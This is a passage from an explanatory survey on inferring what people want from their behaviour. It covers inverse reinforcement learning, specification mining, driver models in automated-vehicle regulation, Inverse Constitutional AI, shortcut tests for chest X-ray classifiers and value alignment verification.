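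The steps aren't equally secure. The second is trivially true. The third and fourth assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, because in a contrived language the correct answer could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fifth only as a conjecture. Their main evidence is that judgments about which choices are irrational differ between cultures and between individuals, and one person's judgment can change when the question is worded differently. They argue that if behaviour were enough to determine which choices are irrational, somebody would probably have found a simple way to do it by now.

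The argument is about an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. A hospital also knows why people train as radiologists and what it pays them for, so it can rule out the possibility that a radiologist wants to miss cancer. This knowledge helps much less with the recall threshold, because a conscientious doctor might believe that either 24 or 9 is the right weight.

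### Adding assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, which they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. The two researchers call these *normative assumptions* and think a small set might be enough to infer a person's goals from their actions.

The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes but make costly ones less often. In one common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to

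exp(β Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting optimally, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong such a model of the person can be before it gives a wrong answer. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error. The noisy model still leads to the right policy if the person's most likely action in every state is one of the best ones, however often they slip. A tired radiologist who occasionally presses the wrong button still meets this condition. The radiologist who overestimates risk fails it, because by their own weight of 9 they should send home everyone with a true risk between 4% and 10%, and they recall all of them. Under the model, these recalls look like a strong preference, and the inferred weight is 24.

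We can try to model the person more accurately. Researchers have built particular biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Skalse and Abate report that this helped in an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021), where wrong models produced large errors in the inferred reward and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

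An analyst can also misread a person's goal by being wrong about what options the person had. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that this mistake can be catastrophic in some cases. If a hospital's MRI scanner is always booked up, its radiologists will rarely ask for an MRI, and an analyst who doesn't know about the bookings may conclude that they see little value in it.

Two models can also predict the same behaviour but explain it differently. Machine learning researchers often assume that people's choices are partly random, while economists assume that people respond to factors the observer can't see. Kang proves that, with matching settings, these two standard models predict exactly the same choices. If a radiologist recalls a patient with a clear-looking scan, the first model attributes the recall to randomness and the second to a private reason, such as something in the patient's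 notes.

### Adding other evidence

We could look at how the person reached the decision instead of assuming more. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds strong cards, but Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want to win money and have calculated from her cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If we could inspect her reasoning, we would see whether she relied on her cards or on Bob's manner, though we would first have to know what each part of her reasoning represented.

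For the recall threshold, the equivalent is to ask radiologists to write down a risk estimate for each patient. If a radiologist writes "10%" for patients who turn out to have cancer 4% of the time, the radiologist is overestimating the risk, and the inferred weight is 9. This also assumes that the radiologist acted on the written estimate, but that seems much safer than assuming perfect judgement.

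Skalse and colleagues show that asking people to choose between pairs of short sequences of events can, in theory, reveal much more about a reward than watching them act. This works better if people are inconsistent. Someone who always prefers A to B reveals only the order, whereas someone who chooses A 70% of the time also reveals something about how much better they think it is. But the result assumes unlimited comparisons, exactly the right formula for people's inconsistency, and that people know what they prefer when asked.

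### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that developers often train a program to predict what people do when the developers actually want to know what people think. For example, a program trained on radiologists' readings predicts what a radiologist will say about an X-ray, but the developers want the radiologist's expert judgement, which can differ. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and after several normal scans in a row they may feel that an abnormal one is due. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no medical system that accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

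They compare inferring a person's goal from their actions to using sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long each sound takes to return, and the crew uses physics to convert those times into distances. Converting actions into goals would require knowledge of psychology, which more observations of behaviour can't replace.

Kleinberg and colleagues' best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. The program that ranks posts put those by friends of another race or religion lower, even after adjusting for how much users said they wanted to see them. The program that suggests new friends didn't show this pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is because people scroll through posts almost automatically but choose friends with more thought. A laboratory experiment supports this explanation, as time pressure seemed to increase the bias. They acknowledge that they have no comparable evidence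 about systems that automate experts' work.

One of their remedies is to collect better data on a small sample, learn how ordinary behaviour differs from it, and use that difference to correct the rest of the data. A hospital could ask rested radiologists to reread a few hundred scans with the full patient history, and compare these readings with the originals. Somebody still has to decide that the rested reading is the real judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that a normative assumption, but few radiologists would dispute it.

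Kleinberg and colleagues also cite the knee pain study described earlier and attribute its result to doctors' biases. But if the grading scale itself left something out, even a perfect reconstruction of a radiologist's considered judgement would have fallen short of what the hospital wanted.

Two of the same researchers take a different approach in later work. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that people make mistakes and also have different preferences, so a surprising choice could reflect either. They suggest using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people work out what they would choose on reflection, so that the person helps separate goals from errors.

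### Acting and teaching

Most inverse reinforcement learning treats people as if they were doing their work unaware of the learner. Somebody who wants the learner to understand will often behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it down by watching the human. Because the human gains when the robot learns, the human's best move may be an informative one, even if another would achieve more immediately.

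*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and uses it to study larger ones. In the solutions, the human teaches, the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching, and the robot earns more reward as a result. A computer worked out the "human" strategy, so the solutions show what good teaching would look like, not how doctors behave.

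A radiologist teaching a trainee when to recall patients might choose two similar scans, one just above the threshold for recall and one just below it. A trainee who knows these are teaching cases can learn the threshold from the pair, but one who mistakes them for the next two patients in the queue may conclude that most cases are borderline.

A learner can make the opposite mistake with routine archives. As with the size principle, if it wrongly assumes that somebody chose the cases to be informative, it will treat gaps in the archive as meaningful when they are not.

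Teaching also passes on the teacher's misperceptions. Suppose the radiologist who sees a 4% risk as 10% picks one scan that seems to carry a 9% risk and another that seems to carry 11%. If the radiologist overestimates the odds by the same factor for both, the true risks are about 3.6% and 4.4%. The trainee learns to recall patients above 4%, just as they would have from the archive, and still can't tell that the radiologist considers a missed cancer as bad as 9 false alarms. The cooperative game doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the human sees the state of the world correctly. The radiologist would have to tell the trainee either the risk they saw in each scan or how much weight they give a missed cancer relative to a false alarm.

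## Turning observed behaviour into a written requirement

Inverse reinforcement learning would give the hospital a set of numbers, and few radiologists could tell from those numbers if the method had misread what they wanted. Several groups have therefore tried to turn records of behaviour into written rules that people can read and dispute.

A written rule may only summarise what people did. For example, "Radiologists phone the ward after reporting a collapsed lung" describes a habit, while "The ward must find out in time to treat the patient" is much closer to the intent. A log of phone calls is consistent with both statements, so it can't show which one is the real requirement.

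### Rules about the order of events

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens when. The rule about phone calls could read

G (collapsed lung reported → F ward phoned)

where G means "at all times", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "now or at some later time". A log satisfies the formula if a call follows every such report, and a computer can check this. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe this as a very common kind of specification. F sets no deadline, so a call the next morning would satisfy the formula. Some versions of the logic add time limits, so the hospital could demand a call within 15 minutes, but somebody has to notice that the limit is missing.

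In 2018 two groups published methods for inferring such formulas from demonstrations. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues recorded people laying a dinner table with up to eight pieces while keeping their hands away from a centrepiece. Software converted each recording into a series of true-or-false values for statements the researchers had chosen, such as "the bowl is in its place". The method then searched for a formula specifying which conditions must always hold, which pieces must eventually be in place, and which pieces must go down before others.

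It scored each formula by combining a prior with a likelihood. If a demonstration satisfies a formula with N clauses, the likelihood is proportional to 2ᴺ. When two formulas fit equally well but one has an extra clause, each demonstration doubles the odds in favour of the longer one, so ten demonstrations multiply them by 1,024. The researchers took the idea from Tenenbaum's size principle. In a simulated navigation task, they tried a score that ignored the number of clauses, and it favoured simple formulas that ruled out very little. People don't always follow their own rules, so a demonstration that breaks a formula cancels the support from only four that satisfy it.

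The correct formula for setting the table required the dinner plate, small plate and bowl to be placed in that order, because they were sometimes stacked. The method found exactly this formula when its prior allowed only separate chains of steps. When the prior allowed branching orders and the method used all 71 demonstrations, its best formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. People had done this in 67 of the 71 demonstrations, and the four exceptions offset the evidence from only about 16 of those.

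So the same recordings produced either a correct requirement or a correct requirement plus a habit, depending on the researchers' choice of prior. Shah and colleagues point out that these extra clauses don't cause incorrect behaviour. That is usually right, although a robot that couldn't find the fork would never put down the spoon. The formula also gives no reason for either ordering, so a reader can't tell from it which one matters. But anyone who has laid a table can read the clause about the fork and delete it, whereas it would be hard to remove the same habit from the weights of a neural network.

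Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, scored rules by how unlikely someone would be to follow them by accident. Their robot moves around a grid and already has a rule that it must reach a charger without touching lava. A person gives five demonstrations to teach it another rule, that after stepping in water it must dry off before recharging. The researchers supplied four features (lava, water, drying tiles and chargers) and a grammar that generated 930 candidate rules, including "get wet before entering lava".

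Suppose a fraction p of n demonstrations satisfies a rule, and random movement satisfies it with probability q. The score is

n [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

and the method discards any rule that the demonstrations satisfy less often than random movement does. If all five demonstrations comply, the score is 5 ln(1/q). A rule that random movement satisfies 90% of the time would score about 0.5, and one that it satisfies 5% of the time would score about 15. "Do anything" scores zero, which avoids the empty rule that Gavran met when working from correct runs alone.

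The search took about 95 seconds and returned the intended rule. The researchers also show why a rule can be safer than a reward. They learned a reward for recharging while avoiding lava, and it worked on the original grid. When they removed one charger, the robot following that reward crossed the lava, because the benefit of reaching a charger sooner outweighed the penalty for touching lava. The rule "Never touch lava" forbids that route however much time it saves, and it still applies when the robot learns a second rule.

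The inferred rule includes water tiles but not the reason for avoiding them, which is presumably that charging a wet robot is dangerous, so a robot soaked by a leaking roof could recharge without breaking the rule. The method also depends on somebody listing the right features beforehand. If "drying tile" had not been on the list, none of the candidates could have expressed the rule. For radiology, somebody would have to list every feature a rule might need, but part of a radiologist's skill is noticing features that nobody listed.

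### The competent and careful driver

Driving regulators have already written down a version of good human behaviour. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Some of its clauses set numerical limits, such as a minimum distance of 26.7 metres from the vehicle in front at 60 km/h. For conditions that these clauses don't specify, the text reproduced by Lexploria requires the system to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

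British law uses nearly the same words. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and a court decides this after hearing what happened. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles, aiming for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what those principles should be.

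A court can apply the phrase case by case, but a simulation needs numbers. An annex to Regulation 157 therefore contains two mathematical models of the driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. If the model driver avoids a crash in simulation, the automated system should avoid it too. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how each model responds to a cut-in, when a car from the next lane moves into the space ahead.

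One is a threshold model:

1. The other car can drift up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of its lane without any reaction.
2. Once it drifts further, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
3. The model driver brakes only if the gap ahead would close in under 2 seconds at the current speeds.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is a hard stop.

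The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars, then brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a collision is a distant possibility and up to 6 m/s² when one is close. Neither model can steer.

According to Olleja and colleagues, the regulation doesn't explain where the threshold model's values come from, though a 2022 document from the Japanese car makers' association gives some background. Other parts of the regulation imply different values. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses a separate paragraph of the regulation to derive another driver model, which reacts after 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

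Olleja and colleagues could find only one earlier test of the two models, and it used everyday motorway traffic. To test the models when a crash is close, they used a US study that had recorded the normal driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They then removed the driver's braking and let each model take over.

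| Result in 38 near-crashes | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |

When the threshold model braked, it did so a median of half a second later than the person. The fuzzy model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the person. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and the threshold model failed to prevent 3 of those crashes.

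In all three crashes a car moved sideways quickly, and the threshold model doesn't account for sideways speed. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide. If the car drifts sideways at 0.4 metres per second, it reaches the lane marking just as the model driver's 1.15-second reaction time ends. If it swerves at 1 metre per second, it is almost 0.7 metres over the line by then. The model driver always takes 1.15 seconds to react, whereas people react faster in more urgent situations, at least when a car ahead brakes.

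The comparison favours the human drivers because the sample included only events where the person avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing against real crashes as well. The sample may also make the fuzzy model look too cautious, because the original study found its near-crashes partly by looking for hard braking and might have missed careful drivers who eased off early. The volunteers weren't chosen for competence or care, although the researchers excluded events where distraction had played a part.

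There is better evidence that the fuzzy model overreacts. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. In the earlier test on everyday traffic, it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

If the model driver brakes too late, it will crash where a good driver wouldn't. The regulator will then class that crash as unpreventable and may approve a system that crashes in the same situation. If the model driver brakes at every wobble, it will avoid crashes that no person could, and the standard will be stricter than the phrase it was supposed to make precise.

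"Careful" and "competent" can also conflict. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving skill, and warns that a car that is too careful becomes less useful as transport. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024), Reddy, Nassif and colleagues object that simulated tests mostly check whether the car avoids collisions, which leaves out much of what makes a good driver.

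Another approach is to derive the rules from principles instead of measuring drivers. Sogokon and colleagues describe how researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, interpreted the legal duty of "reasonable care" as five rules, including "Right-of-way is given, not taken", and then defined terms such as "safe distance" mathematically. These rules are closer to a statement of intent than a reaction time is. However, critics say they are designed to ensure that the car is never to blame for an accident, rather than to avoid accidents. A good reason to publish the rules is that anyone who reads them can raise that objection.

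### What the newer driving rules say

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that performance must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. The wording in the January draft was "competent and careful", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

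The new rules keep the phrase but rely less on fixed tests. In minutes from March 2026 on GlobalAutoRegs, a registry of vehicle regulation documents, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules depend more on safety management, monitoring on the road and the manufacturer's safety case (its documented argument that the system is safe) than on strict pass marks. In May, the UK proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, whether by comparing the system with a model driver or by assessing its behaviour in some other way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under a later proposal for the same guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, no single approach is presumed better. The working group aims to have the guidance adopted in March 2027.

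Given how the threshold model performed, it seems sensible not to impose one numerical model of a driver on every manufacturer. But two manufacturers could now interpret "careful" differently and both comply, and a pedestrian who disagrees with either has no common text to dispute. The approach is also demanding for manufacturers whose systems learn the whole task from data. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, on systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The paper raises the concern that people can see little of how such a system decides, and proposes working out whether these systems need their own requirements.

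### Principles extracted from people's choices

Language models raise a similar problem, because developers train them partly on people's choices between pairs of replies. The data records which reply a person preferred but usually not why. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge replies. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, published by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues in 2024, reverses this by starting from the recorded choices and looking for a short constitution that would reproduce them.

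For each pair of replies, a language model suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "prefer the reply that admits uncertainty". Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, noting whether it favours the chosen reply, favours the rejected one or doesn't apply. The principles that best match the choices form the constitution.

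To test the result, the researchers give the constitution to a language model and ask it to choose between the replies again. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of pairs on which its choice matches the recorded one:

reconstruction accuracy = matching choices / all pairs

A constitution should be tested against the language model's accuracy without it, because 50%, the score from guessing, is too low a baseline. The model already agrees with people fairly often, having learned something about their tastes in training. If it matches 68 choices out of 100 without the constitution and 72 with it, the constitution has added only 4 points. Findeis and colleagues also ran the test with the recorded choices reversed, so that the preferences the model had learned in training tended to lead it to the wrong answer. The model then did worse than chance without a constitution and much better with one,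 so the constitution must have carried information about the choices.

A principle can reconstruct people's choices accurately without being their reason for making them. Suppose doctors compare pairs of machine-written X-ray reports and choose the longer one in 72 cases out of 100. "Prefer the longer report" would have a reconstruction accuracy of 72%. "Prefer the report that mentions every finding that needs treatment" might match the same 72 choices, because reports with more findings tend to be longer. Reconstruction accuracy can't distinguish between the two principles, a weakness it shares with the agreement scores of X-ray classifiers.

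The doctors can easily tell them apart. If they were shown "prefer the longer report", they would probably say they never meant that, and the developers could then collect pairs in which the longer report is padded. The method is therefore more useful for finding flaws in a set of choices than for producing a requirement to build from.

A short list also loses information. In this example, 28 choices don't fit the list, and they may be mistakes, differences between doctors or signs of a principle that nobody has extracted. The list may also lack a rule for which principle takes priority when two conflict. And the effect of each principle depends on how the model interprets its wording, so a doctor and a model could both apply "mention every finding that needs treatment" and select different findings.

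### Requirements that cover only part of the task

People train systems on examples because they can't write down a complete definition of the task. Nobody has managed to define what pneumonia looks like in terms of pixels, for example. Even so, people can often state some conditions that any correct answer must satisfy. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Learning with Requirements* that developers should write these conditions down before collecting any data, and check the system against them as well as measuring its accuracy.

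One driving example uses 22 videos of about eight minutes each, in which every road user and traffic light has labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. It has 41 possible labels and 243 written requirements about which combinations make sense. For example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once, and it can't move. Researchers trained six models on the videos. Each model scores every label and reports those above a threshold. At every threshold the researchers tried, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one requirement. In one case a model correctly reported a red light, then one frame later reported the same light as both red and green.

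Some human annotations also broke the requirements, for instance by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. The written rule shows that such a label is wrong without anyone having to supply the correct one.

In the medical example, a patient's chance of developing diabetes within ten years can't be lower than the chance within five, because the ten years include the five. Giunchiglia and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, to train separate classifiers to predict the risk within one year, two years and so on up to ten. With two of the four types of classifier, a neural network and a method called XGBoost, the predicted risk fell at some point as the period lengthened for over 99% of patients. With the other two, it fell for about 20%.

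These percentages include every patient whose predicted risk fell, however slightly, and the researchers accept that the direct harm in this example is probably limited. Higher accuracy didn't mean fewer violations, since the type of classifier that scored worst at predicting five-year risk had the fewest.

Requirements can also apply to the data. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe how some early COVID-19 programs were trained on a collection in which the healthy chest X-rays came from children, so the programs learned to tell children from adults. The requirement "patients with and without the disease should be of similar ages" would have exposed this before training, and someone could write it without knowing what COVID-19 looks like on an X-ray. Similarly, the requirement "swapping the letter that marks the patient's left side must not change the diagnosis" would have caught the fault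 that DeGrave and colleagues found in their reconstructed models.

These sentences come closer to the hospital's intent than most of the inferred rules, because they are based on people's knowledge of the world rather than a record of what people did. They also cover much less. Partial requirements like these can prove that a system is wrong, but satisfying them is weak evidence that it is right. A model that calls every red light green satisfies the rule against reporting both colours, and a program that gives every patient a 10% risk of diabetes over any period satisfies the rule that risk can't fall.

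Giunchiglia and colleagues expect the requirements to need correcting. In their proposed process, a team that finds unexpected behaviour at any stage first checks whether the requirements were suitable, then goes back to the data. For example, a hospital might write "the two lungs must not overlap the heart's outline" and then find patients whose anatomy breaks the rule.

They also recommend building requirements into the model, either by designing the network so that it can't break them or by penalising violations during training. This prevents some errors, but the requirement can then no longer serve as a test. If a network reports a light as both red and green, the rest of the car can detect that something is wrong. A network that can only report one colour may report green at a red light, and checking the rule won't reveal the mistake.

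## Tests that go beyond agreement with people

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out cases. Suppose a program matches 950 of 1,000 held-out labels for images sampled at random from one hospital. Its true rate of agreement at that hospital is then very probably between 93% and 97%. This is useful to know because a program that had only memorised its training images would do much worse.

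A larger sample would narrow the range, but the result would still apply only to images from the same source and to labels from the same readers. It also wouldn't show which rule the program follows, because any two rules that give the same answers on those 1,000 images get the same score.

### Cases on which rival rules disagree

A test can separate two rules only if it includes a case where they give different answers. The pneumothorax models described earlier seemed to rely on chest drains, so the two features to vary are the collapsed lung and the drain. This table gives the answers of four rules that such a model might have learned:

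| X-ray | Report a collapsed lung | Report a drain | Report either | Report only both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with a drain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Drain, no collapsed lung | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No | No | No |

All four rules agree on the top and bottom rows, and most images in an ordinary archive belong there. The two middle rows together identify the rule. To build the test, a team needs to:

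1. Write down the intended rule and a rival rule that would also fit the training data.
2. Label the test images for the irrelevant feature as well as for the disease.
3. Collect equal numbers of all four kinds of image.
4. Score the matched images (top and bottom rows) separately from the mismatched ones (middle rows).

Kina and Petersen ran this test in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, using 100 CheXpert images. They trained a standard network ten times on data in which drains and collapsed lungs usually went together. Its average AUC was an almost perfect 0.995 on the matched images but 0.226 on the mismatched ones, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When one patient had a collapsed lung and no drain, and another had a drain and no collapsed lung, the network gave the second patient the higher score about 77% of the time.

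Kina and Petersen then corrected the network's scores separately for images with and without drains. This brought the AUC to 0.73 on both sets, so the network had probably learned some real signs of the disease as well. The correction works only if the hospital knows whether each new patient has a drain.

The test also depends on labels for the irrelevant feature, which archives often lack. CheXpert doesn't label drains, so Kina and Petersen trained a second network to find them and kept only the images it was most confident about. Their test may leave out drains that are hard to see. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes the same problem with ChestX-ray14. That team's drain detector found every drain in a held-out test, but the labels it gave the remaining images were predictions that nobody had checked.

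A model needn't follow any of the four rules exactly. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports MedCLIP's confidence on the four kinds of image in ChestX-ray14. Its final confidence was between 0.35 and 0.41 when the patient had a collapsed lung and below 0.25 otherwise, so it responded to the disease. But among patients without a collapsed lung, its confidence was still higher for those with a drain.

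### Editing X-rays to create missing cases

Mismatched images can be rare. In the public collection CANDID-PTX, only 1% of images show a drain without a collapsed lung, and the test set had 16 of them. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made more by editing real X-rays. They trained an image generator on 487,680 chest X-rays, marked the collapsed lung as the area to change and the drain as the area to keep, and had the generator redraw each image as a normal chest. This produced over 600 images of a drain with no collapsed lung. They also removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 images while keeping the letters and other marks that DeGrave and colleagues had found to act as shortcuts.

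| Classifier | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, trained on other data and also taught to outline the disease and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, positive and negative images from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, all images from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The ordinary test couldn't distinguish between the two pneumothorax classifiers. It also gave the higher score to the COVID-19 classifier that relied on the shortcut, so a hospital choosing between the two COVID-19 classifiers by score would have bought that one.

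Every edited image shows a patient without the disease, so a program that always output "no" would score 100%. A complete test also needs images of collapsed lungs without drains.

The edits can be faulty too. An image generator learns from the same kind of archive as the classifier, and Pérez-García and colleagues found that an earlier editing method could remove the drain as well when told to remove the disease. They solved this by marking the area to keep. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), readers who didn't know which method had produced each image judged 197 of 240 RadEdit edits valid, compared with 224 for a newer method. If a similar share of the pneumothorax edits were faulty, that could explain the more robust classifier's fall from 93.7% to 81.7%, but not the other's fall to 17.9%.

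A harder problem is that somebody has to suspect the drain first. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to study the data and the model to guess how the model might fail. Testing every combination of features isn't practical, because ten yes-or-no features plus the disease would require 2,048 kinds of image.

### A driving test for goals

For a system that pursues a goal, a tester can check the goal as well as the answers. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design the equivalent of a driving test, a short set of questions that shows whether any robot's goal fits a person's. They describe goals as rewards, as in inverse reinforcement learning. A robot is aligned with a person to within ε if, in every state s,

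V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

Here V\*(s) is the highest value achievable from that state under the person's reward, and V^π(s) is the value the robot's policy π achieves under the same reward.

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the robot's reward needn't equal the person's. The test only has to show that the robot's reward leads to acceptable behaviour, which takes less information than working out the person's reward.

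Suppose a hospital considers a missed cancer as bad as 24 false alarms, so it wants to recall every patient with a risk above 4%. Its patients fall into three groups, with risks of 2%, 6% and 10%. Planning software knows these risks and treats a missed cancer as being as bad as w false alarms. The tester can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the right action for each group. The hospital sends the 2% group home and recalls the other two.
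2. Work out which values of w would make the software choose each action. Sending the 2% group home requires w to be below 49, recalling the 6% group requires it to be above 15.7, and recalling the 10% group requires it to be above 9.
3. Drop any condition that follows from the others. A weight above 15.7 is also above 9, so the 10% group adds nothing.
4. Check that the software's w lies between 15.7 and 49, or ask whether it would recall patients with risks of 2% and 6%.

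Software with a weight of 9 fails because it would send the 6% group home. Software with a weight of 40 passes. But if the hospital later takes on patients with a 3% risk, the software with a weight of 40 will recall them even though the hospital would send them home. The result holds only for the situations that the tester used to build the test.

With more features, each condition takes the form

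w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

where w′ is the robot's list of weights, a is a right action, b is a wrong one, and Φ gives the expected discounted total of each feature after that action. The inequality has to be strict, to exclude a reward of zero everywhere, under which the robot might do anything.

Brown and colleagues prove that such a test can be exact if the robot acts optimally for its own reward, this reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the person's reward uses the same features. The tester must also be able to query the robot's reward, its values for states and actions, or its preferences between sequences of events.

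Watching what the robot does isn't enough without further assumptions. A robot that chooses between recalling and sending home by tossing a coin will pass a ten-question test about once in 1,024 attempts, and no finite number of questions reduces that chance to zero.

Most people can't write down their reward, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from choices. In a driving simulation, software showed a person pairs of routes past another car, recorded which route the person preferred, and selected the most informative pairs for the robot to answer. With a simulated person whose reward the researchers knew, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was only 72% accurate, but we can't tell from a pilot how much better a developed version would do.

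This method doesn't suit the X-ray classifier, which maps images to labels and has no known reward to query. It suits planning systems better, but it assumes that the robot's answers reflect the reward it acts on, so a system that gave the right answers but acted on a different reward would pass.

### Holding out whole requirements

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) represent what people want as a large collection of separate requirements rather than a single reward. Developers train a model on some of these requirements and then test it on others it hasn't encountered. Like held-out examples, the held-out requirements show whether the model has learned more than what it was trained on.

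Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this Aligned-PAC learning. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a branch of learning theory used to work out how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence.

They treat each requirement as a proxy with three parts:

- A loss, which measures how badly the model does on one case, from 0 to 1.
- A distribution, which determines the cases that the requirement covers.
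- A threshold, which is the highest average loss that people will accept.

A hospital could count each missed collapsed lung as a loss of 1, apply this to X-rays without chest drains, and set the threshold at 0.05. The model would then meet the requirement if it missed at most 5% of those cases.

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Some human habits are bad, such as rolling through a stop sign. The average loss can also hide dangerous behaviour. Suppose one situation in 10,000 contains a hazard, human drivers always avoid it, and model A assigns a 50% probability to hitting it. The usual penalty for this prediction is ln 2, or about 0.69, which adds only 0.00007 to the average over all situations. If model A also predicts where people drive on a wide, empty road well enough to lower its average loss by 0.0001 relative to model B, it gets the better score,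 even if model B always avoids the hazard.

With separate proxies, one requirement covers imitation on ordinary roads and another covers collisions in hazardous situations. Once the model meets the imitation threshold, imitating people more closely doesn't improve its score, so it can't make up for collisions. Developers can also give the collision requirement a large weight, however rare hazards are on real roads.

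To find out whether success carries over to new requirements, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a misalignment gap. Let r be the model's average loss on a requirement and τ the threshold. The violation is (r − τ)² if r is above τ, and zero otherwise. The gap G is then

G = average violation across all requirements − average violation across the training requirements

Both the gap and the violation on the training requirements must be small, because a model that fails its training requirements and new ones equally badly has no gap.

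Their first theorem gives the size of a test that will estimate G to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The tester draws N fresh requirements and k examples for each, where

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

and rounds both up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. This gives N = 3,506 and k = 10, and the test runs as follows:

1. Finish training and fix the model.
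2. Draw 3,506 fresh requirements from the whole population of requirements, and 10 new examples for each.
3. Calculate the violation for each requirement and average them.
4. Make another 3,506 draws from the training requirements, where the same one may come up repeatedly, and again use 10 new examples each time.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

Each side needs 35,060 examples, or 70,120 in total. Using 10 examples per requirement can bias each average upwards by up to 0.025, and sampling the requirements adds an error of up to 0.025 at this level of confidence. The error is therefore at most 0.05 for each average and 0.1 for the difference.

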